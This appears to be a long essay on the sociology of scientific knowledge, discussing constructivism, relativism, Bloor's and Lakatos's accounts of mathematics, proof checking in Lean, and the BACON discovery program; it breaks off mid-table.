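Latour and Woolgar accepted that their argument applied to itself, making their own account one more construction. Their draft ended by calling the analysis "ultimately unconvincing", and the publisher made them remove the sentence. But if readers have no more reason to believe this account than the scientists' own, they are free to prefer the scientists' version, in which Burgus discovered what TRF is.

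### Hacking's three points

Ian Hacking thought the two sides were often talking past each other. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), he identified three points on which they really disagreed and invited readers to score themselves on each from 1 to 5, with 5 the most constructivist. He gave himself 2, 4 and 3.

On contingency, the question of whether an equally successful science could have had different content, he leaned towards the realists. Latour and Woolgar point out that without Guillemin's gamble, physiologists would have gone on studying TRF with crude extracts. That history is believable, but the physiologists in it know less about TRF than actual physiologists do. The constructivist needs a believable history in which physiologists know as much about TRF as actual physiologists do, but what they know is incompatible with what we know.

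Hacking leaned toward "nominalism", his name for the view that the world does not come already sorted into categories. The case of TRF gives some support to both sides. Schally called the substance a hormone, which placed it in an existing class, and Guillemin called it a factor, which left room for a new one. Nothing in the molecule decided between the names. But it is much harder to imagine a useful chemistry that did not distinguish histidine from proline.

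Chemists have accepted the structure of TRF since 1969. Hacking also asked whether the reasons for such stability lie within the science, in the evidence, or outside it. Latour and Woolgar's explanation does not fit neatly into either category. They say that anyone could in principle dispute the mass spectrometer, but that doing so would mean challenging so much established theory that nobody will bother. They add that the instrument is "no more truthful" than the cheaper method Schally had used, only more powerful.

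Some results surely do last because they are hard to challenge, but the reason for the difficulty matters. If a critic would need her own laboratory, the result may be stable and wrong. Results from the mass spectrometer are hard to challenge largely because a critic would have to explain away thousands of other identifications that chemists have made with it and checked by other means. In that case the evidence and the difficulty are much the same thing, which is perhaps why Hacking put himself in the middle.

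### The science wars

In the 1990s the dispute reached the newspapers, mainly in the United States. In *Higher Superstition* (1994), the biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt attacked academics who, they said, criticised sciences they did not understand. In 1996 *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal in an issue on the "Science Wars". Sokal argued in it that quantum gravity is a social and linguistic construct. He then announced that the article was a parody, written to see whether the editors would print nonsense if it sounded good and "flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions".

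The hoax embarrassed the editors, who had not asked a physicist to read the article. It provides little evidence about sociologists of science, most of whom published elsewhere and had spent years learning the physics or biology they wrote about. Several physics journals were similarly embarrassed in 2002, when it emerged that they had accepted papers by the brothers Igor and Grichka Bogdanov that many physicists considered meaningless, but nobody concluded from this that physics was empty. The dispute died down after some of the opponents met in 1997, and Sokal, Weinberg and Shapin all contributed to a joint book, *The One Culture?* (2001).

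Latour was baffled when a colleague asked him whether he believed in reality. He protests in *Do You Believe in Reality* that science studies had "added reality to science, not withdrawn any from it", by replacing philosophers' lifeless picture of scientists with living people, instruments and know-how. That is a fair description of *Laboratory Life*, but it leaves open whether the hormone TRF existed in 1960.

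In his 2004 essay "Why Has Critique Run Out of Steam?", Latour discussed a memo in which the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised politicians to stress the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour wrote that "dangerous extremists are using the very same argument of social construction" against evidence that could save lives, and he wondered whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies.

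Luntz's advice takes a plain assertion, that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and adds qualifiers until it reads like a disputed claim, which moves it down the scale in *Laboratory Life*. The method is older than the book. A tobacco company wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo. People who deny climate change also rarely argue like Bloor. They usually explain climate scientists' beliefs by grants and politics but their own by the evidence, which Bloor's symmetry principle forbids.

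So constructivists probably gave the deniers little that they lacked. But there is at least one case of direct help. In 2005 Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science, testified in a Pennsylvania court for a school board that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design as an alternative to evolution, though the board lost. The more serious complaint is that *Laboratory Life* offers no way to tell a good qualifier from a bad one. The scientist who raised melatonin had named a specific error that an experiment could look for, whereas Luntz's doubts would have served his purpose whether or not the climate was warming.

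Recent defenders of the field take this problem more seriously. In *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (Farrar, 2026), Sheila Jasanoff, who has spent her career studying how governments and courts use science, says that science has always had patrons with political interests, but that they used to leave scientists some freedom to decide what counted as good science. The worry now, she says, is that explicit political agendas will decide it. This worry makes sense only if scientific standards are more than politics.

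Jasanoff still holds that the same evidence often allows several readings. She compares this to the photograph of a dress that spread online in 2015, which some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The comparison is good partly because the dress had an actual colour, and anyone who went to the shop could see that it was blue and black. For matters that are harder to check, such as how to control an epidemic, she suggests asking who posed the question to the experts, on what authority and evidence they speak, who oversees them, and how critics can be heard and disagreements settled. These are sensible questions, and a climate panel would do better on them than a tobacco company, but none directly addresses how often the experts have been right.

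## Does the case for relativism hold up?

To find out how often experts have been right, people need standards for judging evidence. In their 1982 essay "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge", Barry Barnes and David Bloor argued that every such standard belongs to some community and that none is correct for everyone. The essay became the best-known defence of relativism by sociologists of science. Bloor told Briatte he remembered the editors of an American collection on relativism rejecting it because it was relativist.

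### What Barnes and Bloor claimed

*The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge* (Schantz and Seidel 2011) collects essays for and against relativism. In one of them, the philosopher Harvey Siegel points out that Barnes and Bloor made two claims, one much stronger than the other.

The modest claim is that all beliefs are on a par "with respect to the causes of their credibility". On this view, sociologists should ask who taught a belief, which authorities back it and whose interests it suits, whether or not they hold it themselves. This is close to the symmetry principle, and Siegel does not object to it.

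Barnes and Bloor's bold claim is that there are "no context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality". They imagine two tribes, each with its own beliefs and its own idea of what supports a belief. A member of either tribe can argue for the tribe's standards, but the argument will eventually rest on some principle or supposed fact that only that tribe accepts. For Barnes and Bloor, calling a belief "really rational" adds nothing to saying that some community accepts it as rational.

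Neither claim implies that all beliefs are equally true. Barnes and Bloor rejected that version of relativism as incoherent, because if all beliefs were equally true, the belief that they are not would also be true. A relativist of their kind can say that the Earth moves and that anyone who denies it is wrong, but she cannot say that her grounds for thinking so would be good grounds in every community.

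Bloor sometimes makes relativism sound milder than this. He told Briatte that it means rejecting absolute knowledge, which is knowledge that is certain, unqualified and unchanging, and that all scientific knowledge is partial and open to revision. Most realists would agree, so this cannot be what divides them from Bloor. A theory can be uncertain and only approximately true while the evidence for it is good by standards that hold for everyone.

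The word "relativism" still causes confusion. In June 2026, *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* (Leiter, 2026) discussed a report on the state of the humanities that Paul Boghossian had helped to write. Boghossian had explained that "relativism" in the report meant "the very narrow view that epistemic values are always relative to nonepistemic values", such as moral or practical ones. Barnes and Bloor's bold claim of 1982 is a different view. A tribe could have its own standards of evidence without deriving them from its morals or politics, so refuting the narrow view would not refute theirs.

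### Relativism as a rule of method

Harry Collins defends a weaker position, which treats relativism as a matter of method. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he says he came to this view in 1980. The sociologist Trevor Pinch describes this methodological relativism as the minimum that anyone needs to do empirical work in the sociology of scientific knowledge.

*What's wrong with relativism?* (Collins, 1998) illustrates the rule with the search for the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether and found practically none. Dayton Miller later repeated the experiment with a more sensitive instrument, measured a drift of 11 kilometres per second and won a prize for it. Physicists today are sure that Miller was wrong, because they accept Einstein's special theory of relativity. But Collins says that a historian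 who asks why most physicists believed Michelson and Morley must not answer "because special relativity is true". Physicists were still arguing about that at the time, so the answer would be circular.

The rule is sensible for that question, but other questions need different answers. In 1955 the physicist Robert Shankland and his colleagues traced most of Miller's drift to temperature changes around his apparatus. Einstein had suspected a temperature error as early as 1925, and such suspicions can help explain why Miller's colleagues doubted him. The 1955 analysis came too late to explain their doubts, but it does help explain why he measured a drift of 11 kilometres per second.

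Collins had to apply the rule to an ongoing dispute. In 1989 a group of physicists reported that bar detectors like Joseph Weber's had responded to a supernova, an exploding star, seen in 1987. By the usual theory, the bars could have responded only if the explosion had turned 2,400 solar masses into gravitational waves, roughly a hundred times the mass of the star. The physicists called this incredible but thought they should report what they had found. *Physical Review* rejected their paper. After another journal accepted it, *Physical Review* published a criticism of it and then rejected the physicists' reply.

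Collins thought that if he sided with the majority, he would be claiming to understand the physics better than some of the physicists he was studying. He asked instead how people came to be persuaded, and noticed that outsiders saw a different part of the debate than insiders did. A sociologist can work this way while believing that the reported signal was certainly a mistake. Because the method requires sociologists not to say who is right, it doesn't support the claim that nobody is right by any standard beyond their own community's, and Barnes and Bloor needed separate arguments for it.

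### Three points and many curves

One argument for relativism starts from underdetermination. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, Bloor wrote that experience never supports only one theory, so something besides the physical world has to guide the choice between theories. He concluded that the "theoretical component of knowledge is a social component". Schantz and Seidel trace this line of thought to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

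A simple example from geometry shows how much of this is true. Suppose a researcher measures a quantity *y* at three values of *x* and gets the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line *y* = *x* passes through all three. So does every curve of the form

*y* = *x* + *k* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

whatever number *k* is, because the added term is zero when *x* is 0, 1 or 2. The three points are therefore compatible with infinitely many curves, which disagree about everything else.

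| Value of *k* | Value of *y* at *x* = 3 | Value of *y* at *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the straight line) | 3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 3.006 | 10.72 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 82 |
| 1 | 9 | 730 |

Now the researcher measures a fourth point and gets (3, 3). If the measurement is exact, only *k* = 0 fits. If it could be off by 0.1 either way, every *k* between about −0.017 and 0.017 fits. Even with exact measurements, she could add a further term, *m* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), which is zero at all four points for any *m*. More data will always rule out some curves, but no finite number of points will leave only one.

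Larry Laudan accepted all this in his 1990 essay "Demystifying Underdetermination" but denied that relativism follows. Two theories can fit the same data without being equally well supported by it. Suppose that before taking the fourth measurement the researcher thought that either the line was right or *k* had some value between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The curves' predictions for the fourth point are spread evenly from −3 to 9, so if one of the curves was right, the chance of a reading between 2.9 and 3.1 was only 1 in 60. If the line was right, such a reading was almost certain. The reading therefore favours the line over the other curves, taken together, by about 60 to 1, although infinitely many of them still fit.

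Laudan also objected that when the evidence leaves a choice open, something other than social factors may settle it. The researcher might prefer the line because it is easy to draw, or because similar quantities have turned out to lie on lines before. She might toss a coin, or decline to choose until she has more data. Any of these could explain her decision, and a sociologist has to show which one did. In the immigration study, the teams' training and opinions explained very little of the spread in their answers.

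Bloor's reply, which Siegel quotes from a 2004 article, is that any measure of how well evidence supports a theory will itself "have the character of a collective choice", so weighing evidence already involves a social element. A preference for straight lines could be such a choice. Imagine a community that never records *y* and always records *z*, which it defines as *y* − 0.1 · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). For this community, the curve with *k* = 0.1 is the simple line *z* = *x*, and our straight line is a complicated curve. If its members trust simplicity as we do, they will expect the fourth value of *y* to be 3.6.

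They would then find that it is 3. People can choose their measure of simplicity but not how well it predicts, so Bloor's point does not make the two communities' choices equally good. A relativist can still ask why a method's past success is a reason to use it in future. Anyone who answers that successful methods have usually kept succeeding is relying on past success again.

### Standards that support themselves

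The circularity argument for relativism applies to all basic standards. People defend observation by observing that it works, and defend logic with logical arguments. Bad rules can also support themselves in this way. Suppose a gambler always expects the future to be unlike the past. His rule has failed every time, so by that same rule it will work next time.

Boghossian set out the argument in order to criticise it, and Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, breaks it into six steps:

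1. We meet people with a basic standard that differs from ours, one that they do not derive from any other.
2. We then owe a justification for keeping our own standards.
3. We can find one only by using our own standards, since we have no others.
4. One of our standards forbids anyone to justify a rule by relying on that rule.
5. So we cannot have a justified belief that our standards are better than theirs.
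6. If there were facts about which standards are correct, people could come to have justified beliefs about them. So there are no such facts.

Boghossian rejects the second and fourth steps. He thinks people are entitled to use the standards they already have, and need to justify them only when a rival set is impressive enough to raise a real doubt. The gambler's rule raises no such doubt. But each side will judge how impressive the other's standards are by its own, so each may feel entitled to ignore the other.

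The last step looks weaker to me, because it is unclear why a fact about standards must be one that we can establish without arguing in a circle. A reliabilist will say that eyesight is a good source of belief if it usually leads to the truth, even if nobody can check this without relying on eyesight. The ban on circular arguments is also one of our own standards, as Kusch's wording of the fourth step shows. A community without that ban could accept circular justifications of its standards, so a relativist who relies on the ban has not reached a conclusion that holds for every community. The argument does show that we may be unable to convince someone who shares none of our basic standards, but it is much harder to get from there to the claim that neither side is more nearly right.

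Siegel finds a similar leap in Barnes and Bloor. He agrees that nobody can judge from outside every point of view, and that Bloor is right to call doing so an "epistemological miracle". But people aren't trapped in one point of view. They can leave it for another and have reasons for thinking the new one better. A four-year-old who can count will insist that there is no number between 1 and 2. A few years later she knows that there are many, and can see both why she once thought otherwise and what she was missing.

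In Schantz and Seidel's volume, Barnes answers Richard Dawkins, who had mocked relativists by remarking that aeroplanes built on scientific principles fly. Barnes cites Bloor's study of wing design in the early twentieth century. English designers tried to follow scientific principles, while the Germans knowingly adopted designs that were inconsistent with them, and the German wings gave more lift. This is a good reply to Dawkins, but it counts against the bold claim. The two groups had different ideas of what a respectable theory should be like, yet Barnes does not say that the German wings were better only by German standards.

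### Galileo and the cardinal

Relativists need a real case in which two sides had different basic standards and no shared way to choose between them. The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought he had one in the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Roberto Bellarmine over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. According to Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, Rorty compared it to the quarrel between Kerensky and Lenin in 1917. Rorty thought no argument available at the time could have decided between the two sides' ideas of evidence.

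Boghossian restates the difference between Galileo and Bellarmine in terms of two principles. Galileo relied on observation, the principle that if something looks a certain way in suitable conditions, a person has some justification for believing it is that way. Bellarmine relied on observation too, but also on revelation, the principle that on some subjects, including the heavens, a person has some justification for believing what the Bible presents as the word of God.

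Boghossian then poses a dilemma. Bellarmine used his eyes to tell whether the Sun was shining or the Moon was half full. If revelation was a basic principle for him, he had no reason for trusting his eyes about some facts of the sky and scripture about others. His standards would then be incoherent, which would justify rejecting them. If he did have a reason, it was presumably that he had ordinary evidence, such as testimony, that the Bible came from the Creator. In that case revelation was not basic, his deepest standards were the same as Galileo's, and the two men could have argued about whether that evidence was good.

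Markus Seidel, a philosopher whose work Kusch discusses, supports Boghossian with two tests. Two communities' rules are not fundamentally different if both are instances of one rule the communities share, or if both communities can derive their rules from it. Platonists trust Plato and Aristotelians trust Aristotle, but both may be following the rule "trust the ancient philosophers". Similarly, Bellarmine trusted the Bible and a modern reader trusts the best physics textbooks, but both follow the rule that a person may believe books that suitable experts have judged reliable.

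Kusch thinks this makes agreement too easy. He offers the rule that if God seems to be telling someone something, that person has some justification for believing it. The philosopher William Alston defended such a rule in a book, arguing that nobody can show without circularity that mystical experience is reliable, and that the same is true of the senses. Seidel answers that mystical and sensory experience are both forms of perception and so fall under one rule. Kusch replies that the shared rule would then amount to little more than "believe what seems to be so". Two people could both accept that rule and still need a revolution in their thinking to move from one outlook to the other.

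Kusch is right about that, because any two communities will agree on a rule if it is vague enough. So Seidel's tests do not show that deep differences are impossible. What matters for relativism is whether the two sides shared enough to recognise a good argument against their own position, and historians can answer that for Galileo and Bellarmine from the surviving record.

Boghossian repeats a story that Cardinal Bellarmine refused to look through Galileo's telescope. The philosopher John MacFarlane calls the story apocryphal. Bellarmine did look through the telescope, and in 1611 he asked the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome whether Galileo's discoveries were real. They confirmed most of them.

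Kusch adds that Galileo accepted revelation too. Both men believed that the Bible, properly understood, contained no errors. They agreed that the Church should read a passage figuratively if it conflicted with a demonstrated fact about nature, and that scripture had the last word on matters beyond demonstration. They differed over claims that nobody had yet demonstrated but somebody might, such as the motion of the Earth. Bellarmine wanted to keep the traditional reading until there was a proof, whereas Galileo thought the Church should not commit itself in the meantime.

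On this account, Bellarmine's caution was more reasonable than the legend suggests. Galileo had seen that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which refuted Ptolemy's ancient system. But the phases were equally compatible with the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) conclude that Galileo and Bellarmine had different but equally rational ways of deciding the matter, and that there is no absolute fact about which way was more rational. They do not deny all absolute facts about justification.

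That conclusion is plausible for 1615 but quite limited. Reasonable people can differ over whether to back a promising theory early or wait for proof, much as particle physicists and psychologists choose different thresholds for a discovery. Later events count against any stronger conclusion. In 1729 the astronomer James Bradley reported a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which the Earth's motion explains. In 1822 the Church allowed books in Rome to teach that motion as a fact. Catholic astronomers could accept the Earth's motion without giving up Bellarmine's rule, which required them to reinterpret the Bible once they had a proof.

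A relativist can answer that the Church had to decide what counted as a proof, and that this was a social decision. Kusch also objects that Boghossian leaves out papal politics, the Thirty Years War and the rivalry between religious orders, and treats standards of evidence as separate from everything else the men involved cared about. A history of the trial needs to include these pressures because they help to explain why the Church condemned Galileo in 1633, but they do not make Bradley's measurements a good reason in one community and a bad reason in another.

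### What a relativist can say about Otto

Boghossian doubts that a relativist could say anything useful about two communities even if their basic standards for justifying beliefs did differ. He compares relativism with the physics of motion, where "the ship is moving" is incomplete until someone adds "relative to the shore". On this model, "Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified" becomes "according to the standards I accept, Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified". The original sentence implied that Otto ought to give up his belief, but the replacement only states what certain standards imply, so Otto can agree with it and go on believing in ghosts.

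The British philosopher Crispin Wright suggested that relativists should leave a sentence unchanged and treat its truth as relative to a set of standards. But then those standards would be true only relative to further standards, and so on without end.

Kusch replies that neither model fits Barnes and Bloor, who start from meaning finitism. For them, a person who calls Otto's belief unjustified is comparing it with cases her community has already agreed about and judging that it belongs with them. She is criticizing Otto, not just describing a set of rules. This avoids Boghossian's objection but brings back finitism's difficulty with shared mistakes, because it implies that a whole community can change its mind about ghosts but cannot have been wrong to call the belief justified.

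### Does relativism refute itself?

The oldest objection to relativism is that it refutes itself, and German critics raised it early against Karl Mannheim. If a thinker's social position shapes political and historical thought, it also shaped *Ideology and Utopia*, and readers in other positions may wonder why they should accept the book. Mannheim answered that he was a "relationist". He held that a view can be valid from a certain standpoint, and that identifying the standpoint shows how far the view reaches without making it false. He also hoped that intellectuals, who came from many classes, could combine the partial views of others, but this raised the question of why intellectuals should see further than anyone else.

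Bloor's reflexivity tenet denies sociologists any privilege, since their beliefs are open to the same explanations as everyone else's. Critics saw this as a damaging admission. They argued that if all beliefs have social causes, then so does the belief that they do, and nobody has any reason to accept it.

The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that a belief with social causes cannot also rest on good reasons. Bloor rejected that premise in 1976, and Gal similarly notes that constructivists deny that a claim must be either caused or true. A medical student may believe that handwashing prevents infection because her professors insist on washing between patients and her colleagues would be appalled if she didn't. These causes are social, but her professors' experience is also a good reason for her belief.

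Some social causes do exclude good reasons. If a government punishes everyone who doubts an official theory, people will profess it whatever the evidence shows, and anyone who learns this should stop counting their agreement as support. The charge of self-refutation therefore succeeds against anyone who treats every social cause this way. Someone who dismisses climate science because scientists have careers and patrons, without evidence that these distorted the results, has given a reason to dismiss his own view too. The charge fails against Bloor because he never said that a social explanation discredits a belief.

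The bold claim faces a harder version of the charge. Barnes and Bloor wrote that "the balance of argument favours a relativist theory of knowledge". Siegel asks by whose standards it does. If the argument ought to convince any fair-minded reader, at least one standard of argument holds beyond their community, and the bold claim is false. If it has force only for people who already share their standards, they have given everyone else no reason to change their minds.

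Barnes and Bloor can reply that their readers do share most of their standards. Kusch points out that people elsewhere can come to accept a local reason, and that everyone might eventually accept it. An argument can persuade people without a universal standard. The claim that no standard is correct for everyone does not contradict itself either. It concerns what justifies beliefs, not what makes them true, so it could itself be true. But Barnes and Bloor cannot then say that someone who rejects relativism by different standards has made a mistake in reasoning, and their essay reads as though they think their opponents have made such mistakes.

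Siegel raises the same objection to the programme's claim to be scientific. Suppose sociologists in Edinburgh and sociologists elsewhere give incompatible accounts of why a group of philosophers believes what it does. According to the bold claim, each account can be credible in its own community, and no further standard makes either one better supported. Yet Bloor wants the sociology of knowledge to be a science that finds the real causes of belief. When Geoffrey Cantor rejected Steven Shapin's explanation of phrenology in Edinburgh, he was disputing what the historical evidence supported, and the dispute makes sense only if one of them could have been wrong about that.

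## Are mathematics and computer discovery exceptions?

Historians can argue for decades about why phrenology succeeded in Edinburgh because the surviving records allow different explanations, but nobody disputes that two and two make four. Karl Mannheim exempted mathematics from the sociology of knowledge. David Bloor set out to remove the exemption, since a programme meant to cover all knowledge can't leave out the most certain part of it. In the 1980s critics proposed discovery by computer as another exception, because computers have no class, career or religion, yet programs had begun to work out famous laws of physics from tables of numbers.

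### Why two and two make four

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, Bloor starts from John Stuart Mill's theory that arithmetic sums up people's experience of objects such as pebbles. For example, a child who pushes two pebbles towards two others finds that she can arrange them in any pattern that four pebbles can make. The German logician Gottlob Frege ridiculed this theory in 1884. He wrote that, if Mill were right, two and one would not make three in a world where everything was nailed down. He added that nobody has ever seen zero pebbles.

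Frege denied that numbers are ideas in people's minds, because then each person would have a private number two. He concluded that numbers are objective without being physical, and compared them to the Earth's axis, which nobody can touch but anyone can be wrong about. Bloor accepted this description and argued that social institutions fit it. A border between two countries, for example, is not a physical thing and exists in no single person's head, yet travellers who ignore it face consequences. On this view, people learn patterns by handling objects such as pebbles, and a community's conventions decide which patterns everyone must treat as standard. Heintz's *Psychologism and the Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics* argues similarly that theories of how minds do mathematics will reduce it to psychology, as Frege feared, unless they account for its social nature.

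Bloor took his account of mathematical necessity from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he says he was going on in the same way. She can't refute him with the examples, because they all stopped at 1000, or with a stated rule, because he could misunderstand that too. Bloor applies meaning finitism to numbers and argues that 1002 is correct because people trained in counting go on that way and correct anyone who doesn't. On this view the pupil does have to write 1002, but the compulsion comes from a social institution.

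In 1994 Bloor applied the argument to 2 + 2 = 4. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2009), in *Mathematical equations as Durkheimian social facts?*, describe it as an argument by elimination. The equation could owe its authority to nature, logic or society. Bloor rules out nature with a wheel divided into four segments marked 0, 1, 2 and 3. Turning the wheel two places from 2 brings it back to 0, so on the wheel 2 + 2 = 0, and the wheel is as real as a flock of sheep. He rules out logic because any attempt to derive arithmetic from logical principles will rely on the arithmetic it is supposed to justify. He concludes that the equation owes its authority to society.

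Greiffenhagen and Sharrock reply that "+" means different things in the two cases. With sheep it means collecting a total, and on the wheel it means keeping track of a position. Most people already switch between the two, as when they work out that three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock borrow Wittgenstein's distinction between a necessity in a system and a necessity of the whole system. Anyone using ordinary arithmetic has to answer 4, although nobody had to adopt that arithmetic.

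The wheel is also a poor rival to ordinary arithmetic because it depends on that arithmetic. The pointer returns to 0 because two steps and two more make four steps, and the wheel has four places. People who use the wheel and people who count sheep can accept both equations without disagreeing. A real alternative would be a community whose pointer, on the same four-place wheel, moved two places on from 2 and stopped at 1, and no change of convention would make it do that.

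Bloor could answer, as a finitist, that this takes for granted what "two places" means. But where the wheel stops doesn't depend on what anyone calls the place, so something other than convention helps settle the answer. Bloor (1998) allows for this in general terms in *Sociology of knowledge*, which says that people's natural reasoning and senses are necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge, and that sociologists study what conventions and institutions add.

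### What counts as a polyhedron

The equation 2 + 2 = 4 is too simple to show a community deciding anything, so Bloor turned to *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), in which the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold the history of a theorem about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. In 1758 Leonhard Euler proposed that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for a polyhedron with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

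Bloor describes the general version of an early proof, based on work by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978). A cube can illustrate the proof.

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of rubber. Cut away one face, which leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Stretch the rest flat and draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10).
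3. Take the triangles away one at a time, in an order that keeps the total at 1, until a single triangle remains. It has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.
4. Put back the face from the first step. The total is 2.

Mathematicians then found shapes that do not give 2.

| Shape | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
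| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Two tetrahedra joined at one corner | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier noticed the cube with a hollow in 1812, and Johann Hessel rediscovered it in 1832. Both had been looking at crystals, some of which take this form. Mathematicians had to either give up the theorem or deny that such a shape was a polyhedron. Those who defended the theorem wrote longer and longer definitions, requiring that a polyhedron be a surface and not a solid, that exactly two faces meet at every edge, and that a path lead from any face to any other without crossing a corner. The last condition excludes the joined tetrahedra. Lakatos concluded that the definitions came last, although textbooks put them first.

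Bloor took this further, arguing that no shape is a counterexample until mathematicians agree to treat it as one, much as a man is not a knight until somebody knights him. In his view, logic leaves the matter open, so mathematicians settle it by negotiation, and mathematics is "whatever is the outcome, and nothing more". He hoped to predict how the negotiations would go from Mary Douglas's theory that a group's social structure shapes its response to anything that doesn't fit its categories. The title of his article refers to her study of the animals forbidden in Leviticus, in which she argued, for example, that the pig was unclean because it has cloven hooves but doesn't chew the cud, and so fell between two classes.

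Lakatos's history is good evidence that people choose definitions, but they did not choose the numbers in the last column of the table. A mathematician who called the cube with a hollow a polyhedron and one who refused to would both get 4. Mathematicians worked out that this is because each separate closed surface contributes 2, and the hollow cube has an outer surface and an inner one. Each tunnel through a solid subtracts 2, so the picture frame gets 0. Drawing one extra edge across the ring-shaped face around the small cube brings that shape's total down to 2. A more general formula that covered the strange shapes resolved the problem, and either side of the dispute over the word "polyhedron" could accept it.

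The choice of definition still shaped what mathematicians studied next. Counting surfaces and tunnels helped to start topology, the study of properties that survive stretching. Bloor concedes that at any given time there are limits to how far people can stretch a concept, and calls the nature of these limits an unsolved problem. He thinks they come from habits and vested interests, but in this case some of them came from the shapes.

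### Who checks a proof

Mathematicians spent about 140 years repairing Euler's theorem. In 1979 three American computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that a similar social process lies behind the acceptance of any proof. A published proof leaves out most of its logical steps, so nobody can check it mechanically. Instead, colleagues hear it in a talk, referees read it, and others simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. Confidence in the proof grows if no problems appear along the way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had proved contradictory results. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof, and opinion moved only when a third group reached the American answer by a different route.

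Mathematicians can accept a flawed proof for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it as a proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails. The method would have failed on that map in 1879 too, so it is simpler to say that Kempe never had a proof. If mathematics were only the outcome of negotiation, he would have had one for eleven years and then lost it.

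De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted to discourage colleagues from trying to prove that computer programs were free of errors. They argued that such proofs were too long and dull for anyone to discuss, and so should not be trusted. Proof checkers have largely answered this objection. In Lean, for example, the user writes every definition and step in code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if one of a few fixed rules permits it.

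Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, together with a version for the proof assistant Lean. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Mathematicians could accept the proof without trusting a referee, OpenAI or the AI, because anyone with the files could rerun Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. They did have to trust the kernel, but it is short, many people have read it, and programmers have written separate programs that check the same proofs.

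People still have to judge whether a formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction between counting numbers never goes below zero, so 8 − 12 is 0. If someone entered the *V* − *E* + *F* of Euler's formula using counting numbers, the kernel could certify that the answer for a cube is 6 instead of 2. A person has to notice the problem and either allow negative numbers or write the formula as *V* + *F* = *E* + 2. People also have to decide whether the definition of a polyhedron should include a cube with a hollow. The social process that De Millo and his colleagues described now applies mainly to definitions and statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

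Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and a certificate from the kernel does not give them that understanding. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The kernel's check could not have shown this, and people will have to study the argument before they can teach the idea or use it elsewhere.

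A follower of Wittgenstein may object that a proof checker still depends on human agreement, because people built it and would call it broken if it accepted 1004 after 1000 when adding 2. That is true and shows that people chose the rules, but it doesn't explain why separately written checkers keep agreeing, without anyone correcting them, on proofs that no person has read.

### How BACON found Kepler's law

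The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought scientific discovery was a kind of problem solving that a machine could do. From the late 1970s he, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow wrote a series of programs called BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. The first program follows a few rules of thumb, which Alai lists in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004). If a quantity has the same value in every case, BACON treats this as a law. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it tries their product.

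These rules are enough to find Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion. In the table, *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and *P* is the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
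| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |

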